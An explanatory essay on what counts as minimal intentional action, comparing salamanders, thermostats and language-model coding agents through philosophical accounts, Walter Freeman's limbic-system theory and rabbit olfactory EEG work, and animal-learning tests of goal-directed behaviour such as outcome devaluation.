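# Minimal intentional action in animal brains and in artificial agents

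## Three meanings of "intentional"

In the everyday sense, behaviour is intentional when an animal or a person does it to bring something about. Philosophers have argued over what this requires since Plato and Aristotle, and a long tradition holds that only creatures that reason can act intentionally in the full sense. Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied the electrical activity of animals' brains, required much less. He held that the oldest part of the vertebrate forebrain is enough for what he called "minimal intentional behavior", in which an animal forms a goal, acts to reach it and learns from the result. If he was right, even a salamander is capable of it. The same question now arises for computer programs, because people give them whole tasks and leave them to work out the steps.

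Here are three cases. A salamander turns its head toward a worm, takes a few slow steps, waits when the worm stops, steps again and snaps at it. A thermostat in a cold room closes a switch, which turns on the heater, and opens the switch when the room reaches 20 degrees. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its outputs can run commands on a computer. One such agent starts with a program that fails a test. It opens a file, changes a line, reruns the test, reads the new error message, changes another line and stops when the test passes.

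All three reach a definite end state and respond to conditions on the way, and people casually describe any of them as "trying". Which of them acts intentionally depends on what "intentional" means, and the word has at least three meanings.

### Purpose, aboutness and Aquinas

The plainest meaning is purpose. Behaviour is intentional in this sense when it is directed toward a future state that the agent is trying to bring about. *Self-organizing brain dynamics and movement goals* (Freeman, 2001) divides this process into two stages. The animal starts and steers its own behaviour from within, and then it learns from the sensory results. Freeman compared this to testing a hypothesis. A thermostat does badly on both counts, because a person sets its target temperature and it works the same way after years of use. The coding agent is harder to classify. A person supplied its goal (and Freeman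 thought that no computer of his day could formulate its own), but nobody told the agent which file to open, and it changed what it did next in response to the first error message.

Philosophers mostly use "intentionality" to mean aboutness, the property that a thought, a sentence or a picture has of being about something. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry quotes, he claimed that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object and that no physical phenomenon is. The object need not exist. A reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed, whereas Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist.

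Intentions have aboutness, as do beliefs, hopes and fears. Someone who believes that dinosaurs died out has a belief about dinosaurs but is not trying to do anything to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing intentionality (aboutness) with intention, because intentions, unlike beliefs and hopes, have a special role in bringing about action. When a belief does not match the world, the believer should change the belief, whereas an agent whose intention does not match the world has to change the world. On the usual view, then, intent involves aboutness (an animal that is after a worm is in some state that concerns the worm), but aboutness often occurs without intent.

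Freeman required more than either of these two meanings. He traced the word to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas and gave it three components, which he called intent, unity and wholeness. Unity means that sight, smell and touch fuse into one percept, and that muscles and internal organs are coordinated in one focused movement. Wholeness is the orderly development of a self over a lifetime, within the limits of its genes, body and surroundings. A salamander plausibly has some of both, since its whole body turns toward the worm and earlier hunts can shape the present one. The thermostat has one input, one output and almost no history. A language-model agent can combine material from many files, but it has no body to coordinate, and how much history it carries depends on the memory its designers give it.

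Freeman also matched these components to three existing uses of the word: purpose in psychology, the healing and integration of the body in medicine, and aboutness in analytic philosophy. Purpose fits intent well enough. But if the two lists are paired in the order he gives them, aboutness goes with unity, which is hard to defend because a road sign can be about a town without fusing anything.

Freeman's history is shaky too. In *Nonlinear Brain Dynamics and Intention According to Aquinas*, Freeman (2008) described the unity of mind, brain and body as the core of Aquinas's concept, and complained that Brentano and his student Husserl had replaced it with a split between inner representations and outer objects. In *Emotion is Essential to All Intentional Behaviors*, Freeman (2000) claimed that Brentano's version served to distinguish humans from machines, but Brentano's famous passage separates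 the mental from the physical and does not mention machines. In the same chapter, Freeman credited Aquinas with a definition of intention that covers other animals as well as humans, and quoted from two of the five articles Aquinas devoted to the subject.

He left out the article on animals. Aquinas, in *Summa Theologiae*, does start from the idea that to intend is "to tend to something". He adds that to intend health is to will it by way of something else, such as medicine, and that a person can intend the end before settling on the means. But he says that irrational animals do not, properly speaking, intend, because natural instinct moves them to an end as an archer moves an arrow. On this view, the salamander is closer to the thermostat than to a person.

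Freeman has some support from later readers. *Approaching Other Animals with Caution* draws on *Summa Theologiae* for an analogous, nonrational kind of intention in animals. He has less support on representation. Freeman praised Aquinas for doing without it, but *Aquinas on Mental Representation*, by Brower and Brower-Toland, treats Aquinas as having an account of it. Freeman said he was not trying to recover what Aquinas meant. That is fair, but it means the three-part concept has to rest on evidence about brains rather than on Aquinas's authority.

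Arguments go wrong when they switch from one sense of "intentional" to another. Suppose someone argues that the coding agent's outputs are about the bug, that the agent therefore has intentionality, and that it therefore intends to fix the bug. This moves from aboutness to intent, but a thing can have the first without the second. A printed repair manual is about engines, if only because people read it that way (the philosopher John Searle calls such aboutness derived), yet it doesn't intend to repair one. Conversely, a critic who denies that salamanders have thoughts about worms may conclude that a salamander cannot be trying to catch one, which follows only if trying requires full-blown thought. Showing that a program has no body, and so none of Freeman's unity, also doesn't show that it has no purpose.

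### Acting with and without a plan

We still need to distinguish intent from mere movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry contrasts a cat that stalks a bird with a fire that burns a log. Both are active, but the cat acts in a sense that the fire does not. The same contrast exists within one person, between raising an arm and having it jerk upward because someone tickles them in their sleep.

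An action can be intentional without being planned beforehand. In Searle's example, a man thinking about a philosophical problem suddenly gets up and starts pacing the room. He formed no intention to pace beforehand, yet pacing is something he does. Pacherie (2000), in *The content of intentions*, explains that Searle therefore distinguishes two states. A prior intention represents the goal before the action begins. An intention in action starts the movement, then guides and monitors it until the action is complete. Every action involves an intention in action, but only some also have a prior intention. Proust (2012), in *Action*, likewise takes Searle to hold that unplanned actions are still intentional and share part of the structure of planned ones.

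This makes the idea of minimal intentional behaviour much easier to defend. Its defenders only have to show that something in the salamander directs its approach as it happens, not that the salamander decided on the hunt in advance. How much that "something" must contain is open to dispute. McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, considers a woman on a kerb who means to cross when the light turns green. On Searle's account, her prior intention is directed at the crossing. When the light changes, it starts to generate intentions in action, which are directed at the limb movements that get her across. McDowell finds this needlessly complicated. He thinks she has one intention throughout, which begins to express itself in action when the light changes and stays directed at the whole crossing as she completes more of it. To have such an intention, she must keep track of how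 far she has got, just as a cook must know that the eggs are beaten and the flour still has to be folded in.

McDowell's version seems harder for a simple animal to meet. A salamander that produced a suitable step at each moment might have something like Searle's intentions in action. To have McDowell's, it would also need some grasp of the catch as a whole and of its progress toward it.

Coding agents often write a list of steps before their first edit. This list may be a prior intention, but it could also precede the edits without guiding them. Its existence is therefore only weak evidence of a prior intention until someone checks whether changing the list changes the edits.

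### Reaching a state and aiming at it

A marble released almost anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Reliably reaching the same end state is therefore too weak a test for having a goal, and so is benefiting from the behaviour. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses plankton that move up and down in the water every day. They respond mainly to light, but natural selection probably favoured the movement for a benefit that varies with light, such as escape from predators. The plankton can therefore gain this benefit without tracking it.

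Engineers and biologists once hoped to explain goal-directedness through feedback, with a goal-directed system being one that corrects its own deviations from an end state. Okasha objects that a salmon can head for its home stream after the stream has dried up, when there is no end state for it to converge on. The salmon's behaviour alone also doesn't settle which of several outcomes it is aiming at. He thinks the most promising remedy is to count behaviour as goal-directed if an inner state that represents the goal helps to cause it. For instance, the system might compare that state with how things are and then act on the difference.

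The thermostat also fits that description, since its setting represents a temperature and its switch responds to the difference between that temperature and the room's. Someone who thinks the salamander acts intentionally but the thermostat doesn't can reply that the setting represents 20 degrees only to the people who read the dial. Or they can accept that the setting is a representation of the simplest kind and say that intentional action requires more, such as learning, or a second route to the goal when the first one fails. The second reply seems better, because experimenters can test for these abilities.

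Clever behaviour can mislead, so we need to look at what produces it. *Portia* spiders appear to survey the terrain carefully, then take detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. In experiments that Okasha reports, the spider turned out to be following a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view, which sets its direction moment by moment, rather than planning a route as observers had thought. The salamander's hunt and the agent's debugging could in principle also come from simple rules.

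### Why consciousness is a separate question

None of these distinctions depends on whether the agent feels anything. Okasha's representations need not be conscious, and Freeman said that intent "may or may not be conscious", giving driving a car as an example of behaviour that can run without awareness. Pacherie reports that, for Searle, an intention in action can occur with or without an experience of acting. *Intentionality* (1984), a review of Searle's book in the *Review of Metaphysics*, attributes to him the similar view that only some mental states with aboutness are conscious.

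Clinical cases show that awareness can also occur without intentional action. William James described a patient with a numb arm. An examiner asked him to close his eyes and raise the arm while someone held it down. When the patient opened his eyes, he was surprised to find that it had not moved. He had the experience of raising his arm without the movement. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated a patient's motor cortex with an electrode, the hand moved and the patient felt it move, but reported no experience of moving it. So a person can be fully aware of a movement that is not an action. Evidence that a salamander or a program pursues goals would not settle whether it has conscious experience, and doubts about its experience are no reason to dismiss the evidence about its goals.

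### Programs and brains in outline

Reinforcement learning trains a program by reward. The program receives a description of its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many trials, training adjusts the program's rule for choosing actions to increase the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is a sum such as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Some methods store only an estimate of the total reward each action will bring in each situation. Others also learn a model of what each action leads to, and search it before choosing. A language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then trained further, often by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and complete tasks. On its own it only produces text.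 To build an agent, engineers run it in a loop: a surrounding program gives the model the task, carries out whatever command the model writes, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a set limit. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, usually stay fixed throughout. Anything the agent learns from a failed test is then held only in the growing text, and is lost with that text unless the designers save it elsewhere.

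In a vertebrate, the brainstem joins the spinal cord to the rest of the brain. It keeps breathing, heartbeat and wakefulness going and contains circuits for many stereotyped movements. The other structures relevant here are in the forebrain. The thalamus, just above the brainstem, passes most sensory signals on to the cortex, with smell as the main exception. The basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the forebrain, help to select and start movements and to learn which ones bring rewards. The hippocampus, a curled strip of evolutionarily old cortex, supports memory for places and events. The amygdala, which in mammals lies just in front of the hippocampus, helps an animal learn what is dangerous and what is worth having. Anatomists often group the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cortex around them as the limbic system, though they disagree about its boundaries. The neocortex is the layered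 sheet that covers most of a mammal's brain and makes up most of a human's. Salamanders have no neocortex, and Freeman found them useful for his argument because he considered their forebrain the simplest of any living vertebrate.

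## Freeman's account of minimal intentional behaviour

### The claim and its grounds

In 2001 Freeman wrote that brain scientists had known for over a century that the ventral forebrain, on the underside of the forebrain, is "necessary and sufficient" for minimal intentional behaviour in vertebrates. It includes the paleocortex, which is the outer shell of the forebrain's oldest part, and the deeper clusters of cells connected to it. He headed the passage with the claim that the limbic system is the organ of intentional behaviour, and he used "limbic system" and "ventral forebrain" for roughly the same tissue.

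If the ventral forebrain is sufficient, an animal that has lost the rest of its forebrain can still pursue goals. If it is necessary, losing it prevents an animal from pursuing goals, however much neocortex remains. By "sufficient", Freeman presumably meant that the animal needs no other part of the forebrain, since he relied on the brainstem and spinal cord to produce the movements.

As evidence for sufficiency, Freeman cited dogs that still behaved with remarkable skill after surgeons had removed all the newer parts of the forebrain, and rats whose neocortex had been chemically silenced by "spreading depression", a wave of inactivity. He had been more guarded in *Three Centuries of Category Errors in Studies of the Neural Basis* (1997), where he wrote that animals without neocortex make poorer use of their senses and act in impoverished, though still clearly intentional, ways. As evidence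 for necessity, he said that major damage to the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and the amygdala, severely alters or abolishes intentional behaviour, most clearly in Alzheimer's disease.

Freeman's remaining argument is evolutionary and draws on *The Brain of the Tiger Salamander*, a 1948 study by the anatomist C. J. Herrick. The salamander's forebrain has a sensory part devoted mostly to smell, a motor part, and an association part that contains a primordial hippocampus. Freeman thought that salamanders behave intentionally, so he reasoned that this simple forebrain must be enough for intentional behaviour.

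### From hunger to the second sniff

Freeman (2004), in *How and Why Brains Create Meaning from Sensory Information*, used hunger to show how the parts work together. Signals from the gut, and from cells that monitor the brain's chemistry, push the forebrain into a new pattern of activity. Chemicals released from the brainstem also help shape this pattern. The pattern is the hunger, and for Freeman it is also the beginning of a goal. It acts on the brainstem and spinal cord, which produce standard searching movements adapted to the animal's immediate surroundings.

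Meanwhile, the limbic system sends copies of the motor command, called efference copies, to all the sensory cortices. They travel through the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway to the hippocampus. They prepare the sensory cortices for changes that the animal's own movement will cause, such as the sweep of the scene when its eyes turn. They also make these cortices more sensitive to whatever matters for the current goal.

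Freeman called this preparation preafference. Freeman (2009), in *The neurobiological infrastructure of natural computing*, described it as the limbic system selectively activating networks of neurons that earlier learning has formed, so that the animal is ready for the likely results of its next observation. A hungry animal is thus readier to detect food before any smell of food reaches it. Reafference, in its usual sense, is the sensory input that the movement then produces. (Freeman sometimes used "reafference" for the internal copies as well.)

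Preafference is easiest to notice when the brain expects the wrong input. Kozma and Noack (2017), who call it reafference in *Freeman's Intentional Neurodynamics*, describe someone who wants milk, reaches for a cup and gets a mouthful of orange juice. The person is startled because their brain had prepared for the taste of milk.

As the animal moves, receptors in its muscles and joints detect the movement, while its eyes, ears and nose detect the effects. These signals converge on the entorhinal cortex, which combines them into one percept, and the hippocampus adds the place and time. Finally, the animal learns as connections in its cortex change to account for the difference between what it expected and what it sensed, and these changes shape its next search. Freeman called this circular causality. In his view, a stimulus usually isn't the first event in the chain, because the animal was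 already looking for it.

Suppose the hungry animal now smells food. One sniff gives the strength of the smell but not the direction of the food, so the animal has to remember that strength, move, sniff again and compare. Freeman argued that the animal can't interpret the difference in strength unless it also has a record of where and when it took each sniff and which way it moved in between.

For example, suppose the first sniff has a strength of 3 and the smell changes evenly with distance over this small patch of ground. The animal walks two metres north, and the strength rises to 5. It then walks four metres east to get round a rock, and the strength falls to 4. If it has stored only these three strengths, it knows only that the smell has just weakened, so it might go back the way it came. If it also knows where it took each sniff, it can work out that the smell grows by 1 for every metre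 north and shrinks by 0.25 for every metre east. The best course is therefore north and slightly west.

Freeman's argument is weaker than he thought if the animal compares only two sniffs. The bacterium *E. coli* compares the current concentration of a nutrient with that of a few seconds ago, and changes direction less often when the concentration is rising. This rule gets it to food without any record of place. Freeman denied that such behaviour in bacteria is intentional, so he needed a case in which the rule fails. Detours would be better examples, as would return journeys to places where the smell has gone.

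### What the rabbits' recordings showed

Freeman's evidence about the brain activity involved came largely from studies of smell in rabbits. Nerve fibres from the nose end in the olfactory bulb, which sends signals to the olfactory cortex. He placed electrodes on the surface of the bulb to record its electroencephalogram (EEG), the voltage that large groups of neurons produce together.

*How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world* (Skarda and Freeman, 1987) reports recordings from five thirsty rabbits. Each had 64 electrodes in an eight-by-eight grid, spaced half a millimetre apart and covering about a fifth of the surface of the left olfactory bulb. Water followed one odour after two seconds, and the rabbits learned to lick when they smelled it. They only sniffed in response to a second odour, which no water followed. Each rabbit went through 18 sessions with ten trials per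 odour. Each trial yielded six EEG samples of 76 milliseconds, three with ordinary air and three with the odour, for a total of 120 samples per session.

Within a sample, all the working electrodes on the bulb recorded the same waveform, but its strength varied from place to place. The researchers tried several features of the recordings and could tell the two odours apart only by this pattern of strength. Their accuracy was far above chance for the four rabbits that had learned to respond differently to the odours, but they could not tell the odours apart in the fifth, which had not learned the difference. The information was not confined to any group of electrodes, so the researchers concluded that every neuron in the bulb takes part in recognising every odour.

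New maps appeared only when a reward accompanied an odour. When the researchers introduced a new rewarded odour, or stopped rewarding an old one, all the maps seemed to change, but the change was only about 7 per cent of the variation that occurred between sessions anyway. This is limited evidence for the large conclusions about meaning that Freeman later drew from such changes.

Skarda and Freeman believed they were the first to show information of this kind in the spatial pattern of an EEG. The psychologist Robert Boynton replied that Donald DeMott had recorded from as many as 400 points in monkeys' brains, and in 1970 had described a distinctive pattern that appeared with the first signs of learning. DeMott's work means they were not the first, but it also makes the general finding more believable.

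### Attractors and sudden changes of state

Skarda and Freeman used the mathematics of dynamical systems to explain the maps. The state of the bulb is the activity of all its neurons at one moment. An attractor is a state, or a repeating or wandering series of states, that the system moves toward and then stays in. The attractor's basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. The marble in its bowl has a point attractor. A pendulum clock has a limit cycle, so it returns to its regular beat after a small push.

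A system on a chaotic attractor stays within bounds but never repeats itself, and two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different paths. Its behaviour looks random, although fixed equations produce it.

A state transition is a sudden switch from one pattern of activity to another. It can happen when the system moves into a different basin of attraction, or when a change in some condition makes attractors appear or vanish, much as water freezes when the temperature falls. Mathematicians call the second case a bifurcation.

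Skarda and Freeman read the rabbits' EEG in these terms. Under deep anaesthesia the trace went flat, which they took for a point attractor. In a rabbit that was awake but not motivated it was low and irregular, which they took for chaos. In a motivated rabbit, each breath in set off a burst of rapid oscillation. They proposed that inhaling makes a whole landscape of limit-cycle attractors appear, one for each odour the rabbit has learned. The odour in the nose selects a basin, the bulb settles into the matching map, and breathing out wipes the landscape clear for the next sniff. (By 2009, Freeman was describing the attractors for learned categories as chaotic instead.)

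Learning creates new attractors. When a reward follows an odour, connections grow stronger between the neurons that the odour excites together, which make up perhaps 1 to 5 per cent of the total. Afterwards, exciting some of these neurons tends to excite the rest. In the model, strengthening these connections by 25 to 40 per cent could make the bulb 40,000 times more sensitive to the odour. An unfamiliar odour fits no basin, so the bulb stays in disorderly activity, which Skarda and Freeman compared to an "I don't know" state. If a reward follows, a new attractor can form. Even after training, about 40 per cent of sniffs of the test odours seemed to end in this disorderly state.

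### The equations

Freeman modelled populations of neurons, not single cells. In each population, incoming pulses produce a slower wave of current in the cells' dendrites (their input branches), and the cell bodies turn that wave back into pulses. The equation for the wave is

d²v/dt² + (a + b) dv/dt + ab v = kᵢⱼ G(p)

Here v is the size of the wave, t is time and p is the pulse density, or how many pulses a population is producing. The coefficient kᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between populations i and j, and G(p) is the input after a nonlinear conversion between waves and pulses. After one brief input, the wave rises at a speed set mainly by the rate constant a and decays more slowly at rate b. Freeman measured both constants under deep anaesthesia, when the tissue simply responds to a pulse and falls silent again.

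The conversion from wave to pulses follows a lopsided S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

p = p₀(1 + Qₘ{1 − exp[−(eᵛ − 1)/Qₘ]}), for v > −u₀

The symbol p₀ stands for the pulse density at rest, when v is 0, and exp[x] means e raised to the power x. Qₘ sets the ceiling, because however large the wave becomes, p cannot exceed p₀(1 + Qₘ). At −u₀, inhibition has stopped the cells from firing altogether. The slope of the curve is

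dp/dv = p₀ exp[v − (eᵛ − 1)/Qₘ]

and the two formulas agree only with the factor Qₘ in front of the braces.

The slope gives the population's sensitivity, the number of extra pulses that a small increase in the wave produces. With Qₘ = 5, a value from the 1987 simulations, the slope rises from p₀ at rest to about 2.25p₀ at v ≈ 1.6, then falls as the cells near their ceiling. A moderately excited population is therefore more than twice as sensitive as a resting one. In Freeman's explanation, a sniff triggers a transition because the neurons in the bulb also excite each other, so the rush of input can raise their sensitivity until the quiet state becomes unstable.

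In Freeman's model, the activity of a single population of neurons settles to a steady state. When he joined excitatory and inhibitory populations so that they acted on each other, the model could oscillate regularly. Linking three of these oscillators with different delays produced irregular activity like that seen in a real EEG. Kozma and Noack report that a larger model built on the same principles has steered a prototype planetary rover.

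### Does the bulb need chaos?

Skarda and Freeman gave two arguments that the resting bulb is chaotic. First, their preliminary estimates of the EEG's dimension, roughly the number of independent variables needed to describe it, were between 4 and 7, whereas pure noise would need far more. Second, they reported that their chaotic model produced activity statistically indistinguishable from the resting EEG. But they acknowledged that chaos has the same statistical properties as noise, so a statistical match cannot show whether the rabbits' brains were producing chaos or noise.

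The journal printed commentaries with the article, and several attacked its claims about chaos. Alan Garfinkel liked the idea but warned that estimates of dimension are full of pitfalls, and recommended methods that reveal the attractor's shape. Donald Perkel found the argument plausible but unproven, and wondered whether the biology required this mathematics or whether its admirers were applying it to everything.

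Stephen Grossberg disputed the claim that an animal could not learn a new odour without chaos. He and Gail Carpenter had proved that their ART 1 network can learn new patterns and recognise old ones without chaos. This refutes the claim as a general statement about learning systems, but it leaves open whether rabbits use chaos, which Grossberg did not deny. Ronald Rosenfeld, David Touretzky and their colleagues raised a more awkward objection for Skarda and Freeman, who had criticised rival computer models because someone has to reset them after each answer. The rabbit's return to chaos with each breath out looks like a forced reset too.

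By 2001, Freeman had become more cautious about chaos. He wrote that nobody could yet prove that large populations of neurons are chaotic, and he classed the resting brain's activity as noise, though in 1987 he had said it was not. He still thought that chaos explained how brains create new patterns. The odour maps are measurements, and attractors are one explanation of them, so the maps remain valid even if the brain is not chaotic.

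### Meaning and representation

Freeman's most radical conclusion was that these patterns do not represent the stimulus. He reasoned that if the pattern in the bulb represented an odour, it should stay the same as long as the odour's chemistry did. But the pattern changes when the reward changes or when the animal learns about other odours, and it differs between animals. Freeman concluded in 2004 that the pattern expresses what the odour means to the animal, given its history and present state. In his account, the information from the receptors only triggers the construction of the pattern, and the brain then discards that information. He even wrote that brains "have no internal representations".

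The recordings are evidence against a fixed copy of the stimulus that stays the same whatever the animal learns. They don't rule out representation in general, because a pattern that stood for "the smell that brings water" would also change when the water stopped. In their commentary, Michael Corner and André Noest suggested that the new maps might carry information about the response. The rabbits could presumably tell the odours apart before training, so they had to learn only which one called for licking. Comparing an odour that means "lick" with one that doesn't cannot show whether the maps differ because of the odour or the response. Corner and Noest wanted to know whether two odours with the same significance would still give different maps.

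Barnden (1987), in *Chaos, symbols, and connectionism*, asked why the patterns should not be called symbols, given that each learned odour reliably produces its own kind of pattern. Skarda and Freeman stressed in the article that no two patterns are ever identical. Barnden anticipated this reply, suggesting that the rest of the brain might pick out what the variants have in common, or that symbols might be a little fuzzy. He added that findings about the early stages of smell reveal little about how later stages use the result. He seems to be right on both counts. Even Kozma and Noack, who admire Freeman's theory, write that the patterns "can be viewed as representations", provided that these are flexible and short-lived.

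Freeman's own account appears to need some sort of representation. In the orange-juice example, the brain is wrongly prepared for milk, and it is hard to see how the preparation could be wrong unless it was in some sense about milk. Freeman also wrote in 1997 that each act of perception expresses "a desired state", which the brain elaborates into a plan and an expectation of its results. That is close to the inner representation of a goal that Okasha proposed. Freeman's denial of representations makes better sense if he meant that brains do not store fixed copies of things and match them against the input.

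### From recognising a smell to having a goal

A larger gap between the evidence and the theory is that the rabbit experiments tested odour recognition, whereas minimal intentional behaviour starts with forming a goal. A rabbit that licks in response to an odour that predicts water may be doing so automatically. Skarda and Freeman admitted that their model covered only the instantaneous recognition of a stimulus and did not explain how sensing and movement work together.

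Freeman observed that several parts of the limbic system show the same kinds of EEG activity as the sensory cortices. In 2001 he inferred by analogy that the limbic system creates its own patterns, and that these form goals and direct behaviour toward them. The claim that the limbic patterns are goals is a hypothesis. It cannot be tested with the odour maps, because similar electrical activity could serve quite different functions in different parts of the brain.

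Self-organisation also does not explain why an animal has goals. Skarda and Freeman pointed out that a storm organises itself but does nothing to keep itself going. A eucalyptus tree does help to sustain itself, by suppressing rival plants and getting extra water from coastal fog. On their view, brains add control of bodily movement for searching, attacking, eating, escaping and reproducing, together with some anticipation of what each movement will bring about. If so, a pattern in the limbic system counts as a goal because of how it guides the animal's movements, whether or not it is chaotic. To test whether it guides them this way, experimenters have to change what the animal wants, or what its actions produce, and then watch what it does.

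## The behavioural test for goal-directed action

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a criterion that uses both of these changes. They argued that an animal's action deserves an intentional explanation only if it depends on a desire for some outcome and on a belief that the action causes that outcome. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they add that the belief and the desire must interact rationally, and that the evidence must come from experiments.

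The rival explanation goes back to Edward Thorndike, who gave the first general theory of how animals learn new responses from their results (Blaisdell, 2008). According to Thorndike's law of effect, a satisfying result strengthens the connection between a situation and whatever the animal did in it. A rat that learned this way presses a lever because the sight of the lever now triggers pressing. Food strengthened the connection, but the rat need not expect food when it presses. Psychologists call such a response a habit, and they call an action goal-directed if it depends on what the animal expects it to produce and how much the animal currently wants that result.

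The criterion is therefore stricter than Freeman's. He required an animal to learn from the results of its actions, and even a rat that acts only from habit does that.

### Spoiling the reward

To test for the desire, experimenters use outcome devaluation: they make the reward unwanted after training and then see whether the animal still works for it. In the classic version, which Christopher Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and got another kind without pressing. Away from the lever, the experimenters then gave some rats the food they had worked for and the others the food they got without pressing, and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until they refused that food. When the rats could press the lever again, it produced nothing, and those that had turned against the food they had worked for pressed less than the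 others.

The design rules out several simpler explanations. Both groups had been ill, so sluggishness from illness can't explain the difference between them. The illness couldn't have punished pressing directly, because the lever was absent when the rats became ill. No food arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't have stopped pressing because they tasted the food and disliked it. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced this food and that this food was now disgusting.

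Suppose pressing a lever delivers food with probability 0.5 and the food is worth 10 to the animal. A model-based learner stores the probability and the food's value separately, and multiplies them when it has to choose, to get 0.5 × 10 = 5. A model-free learner stores only a running estimate of the value pressing has yielded. Half its presses yielded 10 and half yielded nothing, so its estimate also settles around 5. As long as neither the probability nor the food's value changes, an observer cannot tell the two learners apart.

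Now the food's worth drops to 0 while the lever is out of reach. The model-based learner computes 0.5 × 0 = 0 and has no reason to press even once. The model-free learner still has its 5, because nothing has happened at the lever to alter it. It has to press in order to learn:

Q ← Q + η(r − Q)

Here Q is the stored value of pressing, r is the reward from the last press and η is the learning rate. (In tasks with several steps, the estimated value of the next situation, discounted by γ, is added to r.) If η is 0.1, the first unrewarded press lowers Q from 5 to 4.5, and the second lowers it to 4.05. Q is still about 1.7 after ten presses and falls below 0.5 only after 22. Both learners eventually stop pressing, so the difference between them shows at the beginning of the test. Shea (2008) therefore treats an immediate and strong response to devaluation as the signature of goal-directed control.

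*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between model-based learners, which are more flexible, and model-free learners, which need less computation. When one fact about the world changes, a model usually needs correcting in only one place, whereas many stored values can become wrong at once. But searching a model takes time and computation, while looking up a stored value is quick.

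### When actions become habits

Rats seem to use both methods. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. After devaluation the first group pressed less, but the second kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked the food. The task was otherwise the same, so practice alone seems to have turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

The reward schedule also affects how readily pressing becomes a habit. On a ratio schedule, each press has the same chance of producing a reward, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets about twice as much. On an interval schedule, the next reward becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster than a modest rate brings almost nothing extra. Dickinson, Adams and a colleague found in 1983 that interval training produced habits more readily than ratio training. This may be because rats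 on an interval schedule have less experience of their pressing affecting how much reward they get.

An experiment published in 2009 reported that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. People who had pressed buttons for snacks over several days kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, whereas people with less practice cut back. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and her colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training did not have this effect. Two used versions of a task in which people avoid something unpleasant, one used a task in which people work for rewards, and two were independent attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment.

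People may still form habits as rats do, but they may be better at overriding them when they have time. In a laboratory, people know they are being tested and can stop to think about an instruction that a snack or a picture has lost its value. In a 2019 study, another group of researchers forced people to respond very quickly, and well-practised responses intruded after the correct response had changed. Even so, the effect of practice found in rats is not a general law.

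The rats that failed after 500 presses would presumably have passed after 100. A failed test is therefore evidence that a particular action is not goal-directed at that point in training, but it does not show that the animal cannot pursue goals.

### Learning what is worth wanting

An animal can also fail the test because the experimenter did not change its desire. In Heyes and Dickinson's example, an experimenter might train hungry rats to work for sugar water, then make them thirsty instead and expect them to work harder for it, since sugar water should appeal to a thirsty rat more than dry food pellets do. Dickinson and Gerard Dawson found in 1988 and 1989 that rats adjusted in this way only if they had previously consumed both the sugar water and the pellets while thirsty. Otherwise, they behaved as if they did not know that sugar water is good for thirst.

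An animal learns how much an outcome is worth in a given state by consuming it in that state, which psychologists call incentive learning. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, describe this as one of two ways that hunger and thirst affect goal-directed actions. The other depends on cues that were present when the animal earned food. These cues come to signal food, and they motivate the animal to act without calculating what the action is worth.

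The forum post *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* compares the thirst result with one that seems to show the opposite. Rats had learned that a stick popping out signalled a squirt of unpleasantly salty water. An injection then made them crave salt, probably for the first time in their lives. When the stick next appeared, without any salt water, they ran to it and gnawed it, without first needing to experience salt tasting good. The difference may be that these rats were responding to a signal, whereas the thirsty rats had to decide whether an action was worth taking.

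Incentive learning seems to matter for aversions as well. In several experiments, Bernard Balleine, Dickinson and their colleagues found that rats stopped working for sugar water after an illness only if they had tasted it again before the test and discovered that they now disliked it. Robert Rescorla disputed this in the 1990s with results from rats that pressed a lever and pulled a chain, so it is unclear whether tasting it again is always necessary. An experimenter should still check whether an animal has discovered the new value before concluding that it keeps working out of habit.

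### Breaking the link between action and outcome

The other half of the criterion concerns the belief that the action causes the outcome. To test this, the experimenter leaves the food as attractive as before and changes what pressing does. A simple measure of how much difference an action makes is

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

If a session is divided into one-second intervals, and food arrives with probability 0.5 in each second with a lever press and never in a second without one, ΔP is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. Suppose the experimenter then adds free food, with probability 0.5, in seconds without a press. A press is followed by food as often as before, but ΔP falls to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, because the animal would get as much food by sitting still. This change is called contingency degradation. When Lynn Hammond tried it in 1980 with thirsty rats, using water as the reward, their pressing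 dropped sharply.

An omission schedule goes further and makes pressing counterproductive. If food comes with probability 0.5 in each second without a press and never after a press, ΔP is −0.5. An animal that wants the food and believes that pressing prevents it should stop pressing.

This test is less decisive than devaluation. A model-free learner that stores one value for pressing and another for waiting will also press less, because the free food gradually raises the value of waiting from 0 to 5. A decline in pressing shows that the animal is sensitive to the difference its action makes, but it could have acquired that sensitivity by trial and error, without any belief about causes.

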